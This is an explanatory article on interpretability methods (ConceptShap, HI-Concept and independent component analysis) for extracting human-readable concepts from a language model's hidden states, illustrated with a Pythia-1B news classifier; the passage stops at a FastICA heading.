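# ConceptShap, independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders as ways of extracting concepts that explain LLM decisions

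## Concepts as directions in a language model's hidden state

Concept extraction techniques, such as ConceptShap, independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are used to explain how a neural network arrives at an output. They break the numbers inside the network into pieces that a person can recognise and name, such as "basketball" or "stock prices". Each technique takes the vector that a language model has computed for a text and returns a list of concepts, with a strength for each. The lists can differ a good deal for the same text because each technique makes a different assumption about what a concept is.

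*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort news into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. One story reported that Lithuania had defeated the United States 94-90 in an Olympic men's basketball game. The correct label was Sports, but the model answered World, a single token with no reasons attached. Scoring each word for its influence would help a little, but "defeated" appears in war reports as well as match reports, and its score would not show which sense influenced the answer. A list of concepts is meant to show which ones were present in the model's internal state and which of them led it to answer World.

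### From a text to one vector

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds at one layer for one token is the hidden state, and in Pythia-1B it consists of 2,048 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

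h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The hidden state at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because layers pass results to one another only through it.

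A text has one hidden state per token at each layer, but the classification studies mostly use just one of them. In a model like Pythia, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can combine information from the whole text. Le Bail and colleagues list the numbered categories after the story and train the model to reply with one digit. They then take the hidden state of the token just before that digit, from which the model produces its answer. In models such as BERT, where attention runs in both directions, a special marker token serves this purpose. In *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) recommend using that token for classification tasks.

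Independent evidence suggests that models gather meaning at single tokens. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models collect the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks such as commas, and that these marks can matter as much as the phrases before them, or more, for a sentiment task.

The choice of layer also matters. When Le Bail and colleagues trained their own variant of a sparse autoencoder separately at every layer of Pythia-1B, the share of texts that kept their label after the hidden state was rebuilt from concepts fell steadily towards the earlier layers. (In GPT-J, a larger model, it also dipped in the middle.) They attribute the decline to the lower layers not yet having combined the words into a representation of the sentence. For their main experiments they therefore use the hidden state after the second-to-last layer in models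 of Pythia's type. This is sensible, but a vector so close to the output may reflect the model's decision more than the steps that led to it.

Choosing a layer splits the classifier f into f₁, everything up to that layer, and f₂, everything after it. The hidden state for text x is then h = f₁(x), and f₂(h) gives the label probabilities. Attention in the later layers can also use the hidden states of other tokens, so f₂ depends on h alone only if those states are held fixed. Splitting the model this way lets researchers alter h, run f₂ on the altered version and see whether the label changes.

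### Why directions and not neurons

A neuron is one of the hidden state's 2,048 coordinates or one unit inside an MLP. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Early attempts to match neurons with individual concepts therefore had mixed results.

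There is also a mathematical reason to distrust single coordinates in the residual stream. Layers take information from the stream and add to it by linear maps. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate all those maps to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Single coordinates would then hold different numbers, so there is no particular reason for any one of them to mean anything.

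This argument doesn't apply to the units inside an MLP, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which singles those units out. Recent work has also weakened the case against neurons there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. About 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough, a set roughly as small as one made of sparse autoencoder features. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined transcoders, which are trained to stand in for MLP layers and which researchers developed to get away from neurons. In late layers, more than half of the activity came from transcoder features that closely matched an individual neuron.

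The methods compared here work on the residual stream, where the old objection to using the hidden state's coordinates still seems to hold. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many coordinates when they searched the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream as when they searched the MLP's internal units.

A concept can instead be represented as a direction v, which is a vector in the same space as the hidden state h. The concept activation is a single number for how strongly a text expresses the concept. In the simplest case, it is the dot product v · h. For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and v = (0.6, 0.8). A text with hidden state (3, 1) has activation 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and a text with hidden state (1, 2.5) has the same activation, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.6. Someone who looked only at the first coordinate would have thought the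 concept three times as strong in the first text.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds good support for the weaker version, that some concepts are directions. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in hidden states, and adding a direction to the hidden state often shifts a model's behaviour in the expected way. The stronger version, that all concepts are directions, has less support, since there are known cases in which a model spreads a concept over several interacting dimensions or computes it in an essentially nonlinear way. ConceptShap, ICA and SAEs all assume that concepts are directions, so they will probably split a concept that isn't one into fragments or miss it.

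### An encoder and a decoder

If concepts are directions, extracting them means finding a useful set of directions and a way to translate back and forth. Every method discussed here has this form. An encoder turns the hidden state h, with its d numbers, into concept activations z = (z₁, …, z_m), one for each of m concepts. A decoder turns the activations back into an approximate hidden state ĥ. With a linear decoder,

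ĥ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m,

where b is a fixed offset and the v's are the concept directions. The number of concepts m can be far smaller than d, or larger; the idea behind the larger choice, superposition, is that a model packs more concepts into its hidden state than the state has dimensions. The decoder makes the concepts testable. One can feed ĥ to f₂ in place of h and check whether the label survives, which is the idea behind the property called completeness.

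The decoder can be nonlinear, as in ConceptShap, which uses a small neural network. A method can also measure a concept along one direction and add back a different direction when decoding. For SAEs, "the concept" usually refers to the decoder's direction, while ConceptShap's concept vectors are in the encoder.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest instance of the scheme, and the usual baseline. Researchers applied it to the hidden states of small recurrent networks as early as 1991. PCA subtracts the average h̄ from the hidden states of many texts. The hidden states vary most along the first direction, v₁. Each later direction captures as much of the remaining variation as it can while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. The encoder is z_j = v_j · (h − h̄), and the decoder adds the pieces z_j v_j back to h̄. No linear scheme with m directions reconstructs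 the hidden states with a smaller squared error.

However, directions that reconstruct the hidden state well aren't always good concepts. If a story's length changes the hidden state a lot and its topic changes it only a little, PCA will put length first, even if the later layers don't use it at all. Keeping the directions at right angles is another problem, because real concepts overlap. "Olympics" and "basketball", for example, tend to appear together. PCA also gives nearly every text a nonzero activation on nearly every direction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), which treats existing extraction methods as versions of one factorisation problem, contrasts this with K-means clustering, where each input belongs to a single cluster and the activations are extremely sparse.

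PCA has mostly done poorly in tests. Barez and colleagues report that on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models with them, PCA did worse than most baselines, including SAEs. But it has beaten SAEs in some tests of locating where a model stores a variable. High variance therefore seems to be of some use in finding concepts, though methods that use other criteria could do better.

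### Finding, naming and measuring importance

An encoder and a decoder give directions, each of which is only a list of numbers. Explaining that the model answered "World" because of a particular concept also requires naming the directions and measuring how much each one matters for the output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi et al., 2025), a framework for evaluating concept explanations, treats finding, naming and measuring as separate steps, but discussions of concept methods often conflate them. The term "ConceptShap" has added to the confusion because it was originally the name of an importance score and now commonly refers to a whole extraction procedure.

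Researchers usually name a concept from examples that activate it. Poché and colleagues list the five words that activate a concept most strongly and, if the concept can take negative values, the five with the most negative values. Le Bail and colleagues draw a word cloud from up to 500 texts that activate the concept and ask GPT-4 for two keywords based on the top 20. Either procedure can give a good direction the wrong name, because the strongest examples may share something incidental or the weaker ones may be about something else. A convincing name is also not evidence that the model uses the concept.

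The basic test of a concept's importance is ablation. One encodes the hidden state, sets one activation z_j to a constant, usually zero, decodes, and runs f₂ on the result. One then compares the output with the output for the full reconstruction ĥ, because comparing it with the output for the original h would count reconstruction error as part of the concept's effect. For example, if removing a concept lowers the probability of World from 0.55 to 0.35 and raises that of Sports from 0.40 to 0.60, with the other labels unchanged, the predicted label changes from World to Sports. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is 0.20.

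The choice of constant can affect the result. Setting activations to zero can produce a hidden state unlike any that the model normally has, and the output may then change more because the state is unusual than because the concept is missing. Some researchers use the concept's average activation over a dataset instead.

Ablating concepts one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. If two directions carry much the same information, the model can still use one when the other is removed. Le Bail and colleagues saw something like this with a standard SAE on Pythia-1B. Ablating only some of the concepts tied to a news category reduced accuracy comparatively little, but ablating all of them reduced it as much as the same ablation did with their own improved method, whose concepts overlap less.

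### With and without labelled examples

Choosing the concept names first avoids most of the naming problem. The best-known method that does this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The user collects examples of a concept, such as texts about basketball, and texts that lack it, then trains a linear classifier to tell their hidden states apart. The direction that separates the two sets is the concept direction. TCAV then measures whether moving a hidden state slightly in that direction makes a given label more likely.

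This approach works well when the user knows which concepts matter. Barez and colleagues conclude that methods with labelled concepts often beat SAEs at detecting those concepts and at steering a model with them. But someone trying to explain the model's answer on the basketball story doesn't have a list of the concepts that matter. They could test "basketball", "Olympics" and "diplomacy", but TCAV would miss any concept they hadn't thought to test. Collecting the examples is also laborious, and the choice of examples reflects the collector's own idea of the concept.

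ConceptShap, ICA and SAEs are called unsupervised because they need no labelled examples of any concept. The directions they find are named afterwards. Standard ICA and standard SAEs learn only from the hidden states. ConceptShap is task-supervised, meaning that it also uses the predictions of the model being explained as training labels, which favours concepts that bear on the decision.

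## How ConceptShap finds concepts

ConceptShap is based on the idea that a good set of concepts should be enough to predict the model's decision. If someone knew only how strongly a news story expressed "basketball", "Olympics" and a few other concepts, and could predict which category the model would choose, those concepts would account for the choice. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) call this property completeness and train concept directions to maximize it.

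The procedure that finds the concepts can be used without the importance score that gave ConceptShap its name, and vice versa. One could find concepts by maximising completeness and then rank them by ablation, or use the score to rank SAE features.

### From hidden state to activations and back

The user picks a layer and a number of concepts, m. Training adjusts m concept directions, v₁ to v_m, each a vector of length 1. ConceptShap rescales the layer's hidden state h to length 1 too, so the dot product v_j · h depends only on the angle between them. The dot product is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

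ConceptShap next sets every dot product below a threshold β to zero. Yeh and colleagues reason that a high value means the input is close to the concept, while low values all mean much the same thing, that it isn't close. For text they used β = 0.3. ConceptShap then rescales the m values so that they also form a vector of length 1.

Suppose the story about Lithuania's win has dot products of 0.6 with "basketball", 0.45 with "Olympics" and 0.2 with "stock prices". The threshold sets the 0.2 to 0. The resulting vector (0.6, 0.45, 0) has length 0.75, and dividing by 0.75 gives activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A story with dot products of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.1 would get the same activations, because they keep the relative strengths of the concepts in a text but not their overall strength. A text with only one concept above the threshold always has an activation of 1 for that concept.

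The decoder g is a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units. It turns the m activations back into a vector the size of the hidden state. That vector goes into f₂, the rest of the original model, whose weights stay frozen.

Yeh and colleagues use f₂ rather than training a new network to map the activations directly to the labels, because the result then depends on the model under study and not just on the dataset. Training also takes less compute this way, since g is much smaller than a whole classifier.

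In the original work, each input has several parts, such as patches of an image or runs of ten words, and each part has its own vector and activations. The network g receives the activations of all the parts together. When one token's hidden state represents the whole text, there is only one part.

### Completeness

Completeness is the accuracy that remains after this detour through the concepts, corrected for guessing:

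completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the original model's accuracy on held-out data, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A_concepts is the accuracy of f₂ when it receives the output of the best possible g in place of the hidden state. For example, random guesses among four equally common news categories are right 25% of the time. If the original model is right 95% of the time and f₂ with g's output is right 88% of the time, completeness is (0.88 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.90. Without the correction for chance, a useless set of concepts would still score 0.25 / 0.95, or 0.26.

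Training finds a good g, but not necessarily the best possible one, so the measured completeness may understate the true value.

Another problem is that the formula uses the correct labels, not the model's own answers. The model answered World for the basketball story, but if the reconstruction led f₂ to answer Sports, completeness would go up. In principle, it could even exceed 1. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) instead defines completeness by how closely the model's actual outputs can be recovered from the concepts. The two definitions will mostly agree for an accurate model, but people often want explanations for a model's mistakes. For those, recovery accuracy, the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same after reconstruction, is the safer measure.

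Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and it can stay at 0 until the last concept is added. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model receives m yes-or-no concepts, each independently true half the time, and outputs their exclusive or (XOR), which is "yes" when an odd number of them are true. Suppose m = 3 and someone knows that the first concept is true and the second is false. The output is "yes" if the third is false and "no" if it is true, so they can only guess. Any two of the three concepts therefore give 50% accuracy, the same as chance, and a completeness of 0, while all three give a completeness of 1. For any m, leaving out even one concept reduces completeness to 0.

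Methods that examine one concept at a time can miss concepts that are informative only in combination. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV, for instance, might miss XOR concepts because their effect on the output isn't linear. In the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer called the example pathological because a subset of concepts usually carries partial information. The objection seems right for topics and sentiment. The reviewer also worried that if concepts did behave like this, training would struggle to find them, because nothing improves until the whole set has been found.

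### The training objective

High completeness alone doesn't make concepts readable, so the training objective has two further terms, known as regularisers. Training looks for the directions and the network g that maximise

average log-probability of the label
+ λ₁ × average closeness of the concepts to their K nearest neighbours
− λ₂ × average similarity between pairs of concepts.

Gradient methods can't optimise accuracy directly, so the log-probability is used as a smooth substitute. Yeh and colleagues define it using the dataset's labels. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's own label probabilities instead, which is better suited to explaining the model's decisions.

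The closeness term averages the dot products between each concept direction and the K inputs nearest to it. It rewards directions that have a cluster of real inputs around them, so that a person who looks at the nearest examples may see what they have in common. Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average class size, which gives K = 16 for batches of 128 texts with four equal classes.

The similarity term is the average dot product between different concept directions. Subtracting it discourages duplicates. Because negative dot products lower the average, this also favors directions that point away from each other, so "praise" and "complaint" could end up as opposite directions. ConceptShap would treat them as two concepts, since the threshold removes negative values. The term doesn't always prevent duplicates. In an experiment on animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues began with 70 concepts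 and had 53 left after removing near-copies (dot product above 0.95).

Gradient descent adjusts the concept directions and g at the same time. A reviewer asked whether g would have to be optimized again after every change to the concepts. Yeh and colleagues answer in the published version that once training has converged, g is at least locally optimal for the final concepts. Finding and scoring the concepts for a set of film reviews took them less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

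The user has to choose the layer, the number of concepts, the design of g, the threshold and the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂. Yeh and colleagues suggest making the weights as large as possible while completeness stays high, usually above 0.95. The exact values hardly mattered on their artificial test images. For the layer, they advise starting near the output and moving back until the user is happy, which the same reviewer found extremely subjective.

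### The ConceptShap score

Once there is a complete set of concepts, the ConceptShap score measures how much each one contributes to completeness. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. A concept's score is the amount by which completeness rises when that concept is added, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added one at a time.

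For example, suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept B alone has 0.5, and together they have 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes after B, so its score is the average, 0.5. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it comes after A, so its score is 0.4. The scores sum to 0.9. Removing one concept at a time from the full set would give A 0.4 and B 0.3, a total of 0.7. The missing 0.2 is information that both concepts carry, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

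In general, the score of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of concepts that don't include i, |S| is the number of concepts in S, and η is completeness. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the concepts in S come before i.

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the completeness of the full set.
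- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every set of other concepts get the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if a completeness measure is the sum of two others, each concept's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

In the XOR example, symmetry and efficiency give each concept a score of 1/m, although no concept is useful without all the others. Additivity makes it possible to calculate separate scores for each class that average to the overall scores, because overall completeness is a weighted average of the completeness for each class. A user can then see which concepts matter most for recognising Sports stories.

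The drawback is that m concepts form 2^m sets, which is 16 for 4 concepts but 1,048,576 for 20. Taken literally, the definition also requires training a new g for every set. Yeh and colleagues estimated the scores with KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the completeness of different subsets and uses the coefficients as the scores.

The scores describe a whole dataset. A concept with a high score helps recover many labels, but that doesn't explain why the model put one basketball story under World. Explaining a single decision requires looking at the activations for that text and ablating them.

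### The original experiments

Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on images for which they knew the correct concepts. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, in random colours and positions. The images had 15 yes-or-no labels, all of which depended on only five of the shapes, through rules that included several XORs. Each method had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students then looked at the ten image patches nearest to each concept and named the shape that the patches had in common. Eight students judged each method.

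With the new method, the students recognised all 5 relevant shapes. They recognised 3.9 on average with PCA, 3.8 with K-means clustering, and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images and keeps the clusters with high TCAV scores. The other methods sometimes found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked out shapes that were unrelated to the labels.

ConceptShap clearly outperformed PCA and K-means, but the test favoured it. PCA and K-means don't use the labels, so they could not distinguish the five relevant shapes from the ten irrelevant ones. The shapes also appeared independently of one another, which topics in real text rarely do.

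The text experiment used 50,000 IMDB film reviews and a small four-layer convolutional network rather than an LLM. The network classified 90% of the reviews correctly as positive or negative. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% if guessing gives 50%.

To check that the concepts affected the network, Yeh and colleagues took the 500 phrases nearest to each concept and added five random ones to the end of every test review. Before the phrases were added, the network's average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

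| Frequent words in nearby phrases | ConceptShap score | Average prediction after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste, poorly | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, too, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| movies, like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

A reviewer asked for a control that added random words, and later marked the point as addressed. Even without that control, disruption alone does not easily explain the results in the table, because two concepts lowered the prediction and two raised it.

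Surprisingly, the concept built around "not" and "too" has the highest score, even though phrases like "worst" and "awful" moved the prediction furthest. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with mildly negative reviews, which the concept containing "worst" and "awful" misses. This could be true, because a concept's score depends on how many labels it helps to recover, not on how far it moves the prediction.

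However, the scores add up to 0.901, and by the efficiency axiom they should add up to the completeness, 0.97. Rounding could account for less than 0.01 of the difference. Estimation by regression isn't an obvious explanation either, since four concepts have only 16 subsets, which can all be evaluated. The tutorial *SHAP Computation* explains that the regression should also make the scores sum to the right total. The example code in the SHAP library's documentation enforces this by giving the empty set and the full set a weight of 10,000, while every other subset of four concepts would have a weight of at most 0.25.

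One possible explanation is that the empty set had a completeness above zero. Strictly, Shapley values sum to the completeness of the full set minus that of the empty set, and Yeh and colleagues take the latter to be 0. But a value of 0.07 would mean about 53% accuracy with no concepts at all, so the two classes would have to be slightly unequal in size. It seems more likely that the calculation of the scores used a different or less well-trained g, with which the full set reached only about 0.90. The paper doesn't mention the gap. Whatever the cause, the unexplained 0.07 is larger than the difference of 0.026 between the two negative concepts, so I wouldn't

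 rely on which of them ranks higher.

### The remixing objection

A deeper weakness of completeness as a way of choosing concepts is that it can stay the same when the concepts are mixed together. Without the threshold, the rescaling and the regularisers, the activations z are plain dot products. If we replace them with z′ = Mz, where M is any invertible matrix, a new decoder g′(z′) = g(M⁻¹z′) undoes the mixing and then applies g, so every output stays the same and so does completeness.

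For example, suppose a story has activations of 3 for "basketball" and 1 for "diplomacy". Replacing these concepts with their sum and difference gives activations of 4 and 2. No information is lost, because half of 4 + 2 is 3 and half of 4 − 2 is 1. But people wouldn't recognize "basketball minus diplomacy" as a concept. The decoder doesn't need extra capacity to undo this change, because its first layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix, which can absorb M⁻¹ exactly.

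Kůr and colleagues' framework leads to the same conclusion from another direction. They prove that

completeness error ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

Here the completeness error is the smallest error with which any function could recover the model's outputs from the concepts. The output error is the error from feeding the reconstructed hidden state to f₂, and L is the most f₂ can magnify a change in its input. If a set of concepts reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, all three errors are zero. Any set of directions that spans the whole space, even a random set, can reconstruct the hidden state perfectly. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees don't establish that concepts are readable.

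The bound also means that methods trained only to reconstruct the hidden state achieve some completeness without being trained for it. In tests on an image classifier, the output error was about a quarter of the bound at the last layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect f₂'s output. Yeh and colleagues had proved that PCA maximises a version of completeness if f₂ preserves distances and several other strict conditions hold. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so ConceptShap could do better with a small number of concepts.

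The omitted parts of ConceptShap partly answer the objection. Imagine two clusters of texts whose hidden states lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The natural concepts are those two directions. Turning both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first cluster's dot products with the turned directions are 0.71 and 0.71, and the second cluster's are 0.71 and −0.71. The threshold changes −0.71 to 0, but the clusters remain easy to tell apart, so the turned directions are still complete. The closeness term favours the natural directions, which have a closeness of 1 to their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.71 for the turned ones. With λ₁ = 0.1, as in the text experiment, this gives the natural directions an advantage of about 0.03 in the objective.

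So the objection holds for completeness but not for the whole method. The concepts are readable mostly because the method assumes that each one has a cluster of inputs around it. Yeh and colleagues accept that some such assumption is necessary, and cite earlier work showing that meaningful dimensions can't be found without one. They also suggest that when completeness is high but the concepts are unintelligible, the model may rely on concepts people would find hard to understand. That doesn't follow, because a mixture of ordinary concepts would look the same.

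Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested the completeness measure on an image classifier. With random directions as concepts, a trained g recovered the predicted label for 97.6% of images, as expected from the remixing argument. With the classifier's own final weights, which are as faithful as concepts can be, it recovered the label for only 9%, probably because training g failed, since activations along those weights contain nearly everything that decides the label. The random-direction result shows that a high score from a trained decoder is weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

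Kumar and Ahuja also argue that the calculation from concepts to output should be simple enough for the reader of an explanation to follow. A user of ConceptShap sees the concepts and their scores but not g, which does much of that calculation. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced g with a weighted sum of the activations, they could recover the label for 6.3% of images using ConceptShap's concepts and 99.2% using those of a sparse autoencoder. The test is harsh on ConceptShap, whose training assumes a nonlinear decoder, but the result suggests that people can't work out the decision by adding up ConceptShap's concepts.

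### HI-Concept

Zhao and colleagues also object that a concept can help to predict the model's answer without helping to produce it, much as ice cream sales predict sunburn because both rise in hot weather. A hidden state may contain information that correlates with the label but that f₂ never uses, and ConceptShap has no term that penalises a concept for picking it up. Zhao and colleagues found that ablating ConceptShap's concepts often barely changed the output.

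Their method, HI-Concept (for "high-impact"), keeps ConceptShap's objective and adds two losses. One, the reconstruction loss, is the mean squared difference between the original hidden state h and the output of g. In ConceptShap, g can produce any vector from which f₂ predicts the right label, even one very different from h. The reconstruction loss keeps g's output close to h, so an ablation is more likely to reveal something about the model and not just about g.

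HI-Concept's causal loss ablates concepts during training. HI-Concept masks each concept at random, with a probability of 0.2, by setting its activations to zero. The loss rewards large differences between the label probabilities with and without the masked concepts. One concept is never masked, so that it can hold background information that the decoder needs for an accurate reconstruction.

The two aims conflict, since a decoder that spreads information over many concepts can reconstruct well even when one is missing. Zhao and colleagues therefore switch on the causal loss only halfway through training, at which point they freeze g and adjust only the concept directions. After training, they discard concepts whose removal has almost no effect.

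Zhao and colleagues first compared HI-Concept with ConceptShap on a version of the shapes experiment in which irrelevant shapes tended to appear alongside relevant ones. When the shapes were independent, removing a concept changed recovery accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points for HI-Concept and 6.1 for ConceptShap. When an irrelevant shape matched its relevant partner 75% of the time, the averages were 12.2 and 6.0. They conclude that HI-Concept's advantage grows with the correlation between shapes. The evidence is weak, because the gap hardly changed when the match rate was 65% and they used a single random seed. They also report larger effects for HI-Concept than for ConceptShap on BERT and T5 classifiers.

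For a BERT news classifier, removing only the causal loss reduced the average change in recovery accuracy from 10.5 to 3.0 percentage points but left recovery accuracy at 99.9%. Removing only the reconstruction loss reduced the average change to 6.1 points and lowered recovery accuracy to 93.5%.

These comparisons favour HI-Concept by design, because they measure nearly what the causal loss rewards. In a more independent study, four human annotators read 100 news stories with the model's predictions and picked up to three words in each that they thought had caused the prediction. HI-Concept gave those words an average importance of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptShap. But the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and words that seem decisive to a person aren't necessarily the ones the model used.

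A large effect doesn't prove that a concept is clean either. Suppose the output depends only on "basketball", which has an activation of 1, and not on "story length", which has an activation of 3. Removing "basketball" changes the output by 1 and removing "story length" changes it by 0, a total of 1. If the two are instead mixed into a sum, 4, and a difference, −2, the decoder recovers "basketball" as (4 − 2)/2 = 1. It gets −1 without the sum and 2 without the difference, so the two removals change the output by 2 and 1, a total of 3. In this simplified case the mixture does better on the causal loss. The closeness term favors the separate concepts, as it does in ConceptShap, and which term has more influence will depend on the weights and the data.

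HI-Concept also works best with short lists of concepts. On the four-category BERT news classifier, Zhao and colleagues got the largest effects with 5 concepts and more accurate reconstructions with 10. Training failed completely with 50 or 100 concepts.

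## How independent component analysis finds concepts

Remixing a set of concepts leaves its completeness unchanged, so completeness alone can't identify the readable version. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose activations are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one activation gives no information about the others. It does this without using the model's decisions.

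The classic use of ICA is to separate sounds. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) describes two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each person. If the voices are independent, ICA can recover both from the recordings without knowing the weights.

With a language model, the coordinates of the hidden state take the place of the microphones and the concepts take the place of the voices. The model is

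h − h̄ = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_d a_d = As,

where h̄ is the average hidden state. The numbers s₁ to s_d are the sources, which say how strongly a text expresses each concept. The vectors a₁ to a_d, which form the columns of the mixing matrix A, are the directions that the concepts add to the hidden state. Only h is known. ICA estimates a matrix W that undoes the mixing, so that s = W(h − h̄). W is then the encoder and A the decoder. The basic version assumes as many sources as the hidden state has dimensions, which makes A square.

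### Centring and whitening

FastICA, the most common algorithm, first simplifies the data by subtracting the average hidden state (centring). It then applies a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1 (whitening). One way to whiten the data is to run PCA and divide each component's activations by their standard deviation.

Whitening removes about half of the unknowns. If x is the whitened vector, then x = Ãs for some new mixing matrix Ã. The sources are independent, hence uncorrelated, and we can scale them so that each has a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of x is then ÃÃᵀ. Whitening makes this the identity matrix, so Ã is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions, the original mixing matrix A has about 4.2 million unknown entries, while a rotation has about 2.1 million degrees of freedom.

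Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so correlations can't determine which rotation to use. Suppose x is equally likely to be (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) or (0, −1.41). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is nonzero the other is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the four points to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are also independent, because knowing one doesn't help predict the other. PCA can't distinguish the two sets of axes, because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance in both.

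### Why non-Gaussianity settles the rotation

ICA uses the central limit theorem to find the right rotation. According to the theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of two sources usually looks more Gaussian than either source does. The directions in which the data look least Gaussian are therefore good candidates for single sources.

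Excess kurtosis is a simple measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. A Gaussian variable has an excess kurtosis of 0. The value is positive for a variable that usually stays near its average but occasionally goes far from it, and negative for a flat or two-humped distribution.

For example, suppose that 10% of news stories contain a quotation and, independently, 10% mention a sum of money. Rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, each source equals 3 when its concept is present and −0.33 when it is absent. Its excess kurtosis is 0.1 × 3⁴ + 0.9 × 0.33⁴ − 3, or about 5.1.

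An equal mix of the two, (s₁ + s₂)/√2, also has a variance of 1. The unstandardised kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and scaling a variable by α scales its kurtosis by α⁴. Each source therefore contributes a quarter of 5.1, and the mix has an excess kurtosis of about 2.6. For an axis at an angle θ from the first source, the excess kurtosis is 5.1 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). It is 3.2 at 30 degrees and reaches 5.1 only when the axis lines up with one of the sources. Turning the axes until kurtosis peaks therefore recovers "quotation" and "money".

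Excess kurtosis can also be negative, so only its distance from zero matters. In the example with four points, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of −1 before the turn and −2 after it.

ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points, and its coordinates are independent however the axes are rotated. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because only one direction is left once ICA has found the others. If there are several, ICA can still find the non-Gaussian sources, but it will return arbitrary mixtures of the Gaussian ones. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), which applied ICA to Llama 3 70B, warns that some components may contain only noise for a similar reason.

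There is also an exact link between non-Gaussianity and independence. For uncorrelated variables with a variance of 1,

dependence = constant − sum of the variables' negentropies.

Mutual information measures the dependence between variables and is zero only when they are independent. Negentropy measures how far a variable is from Gaussian. Among uncorrelated directions, the set with the highest total negentropy is the least dependent, even if no set is fully independent.

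### FastICA

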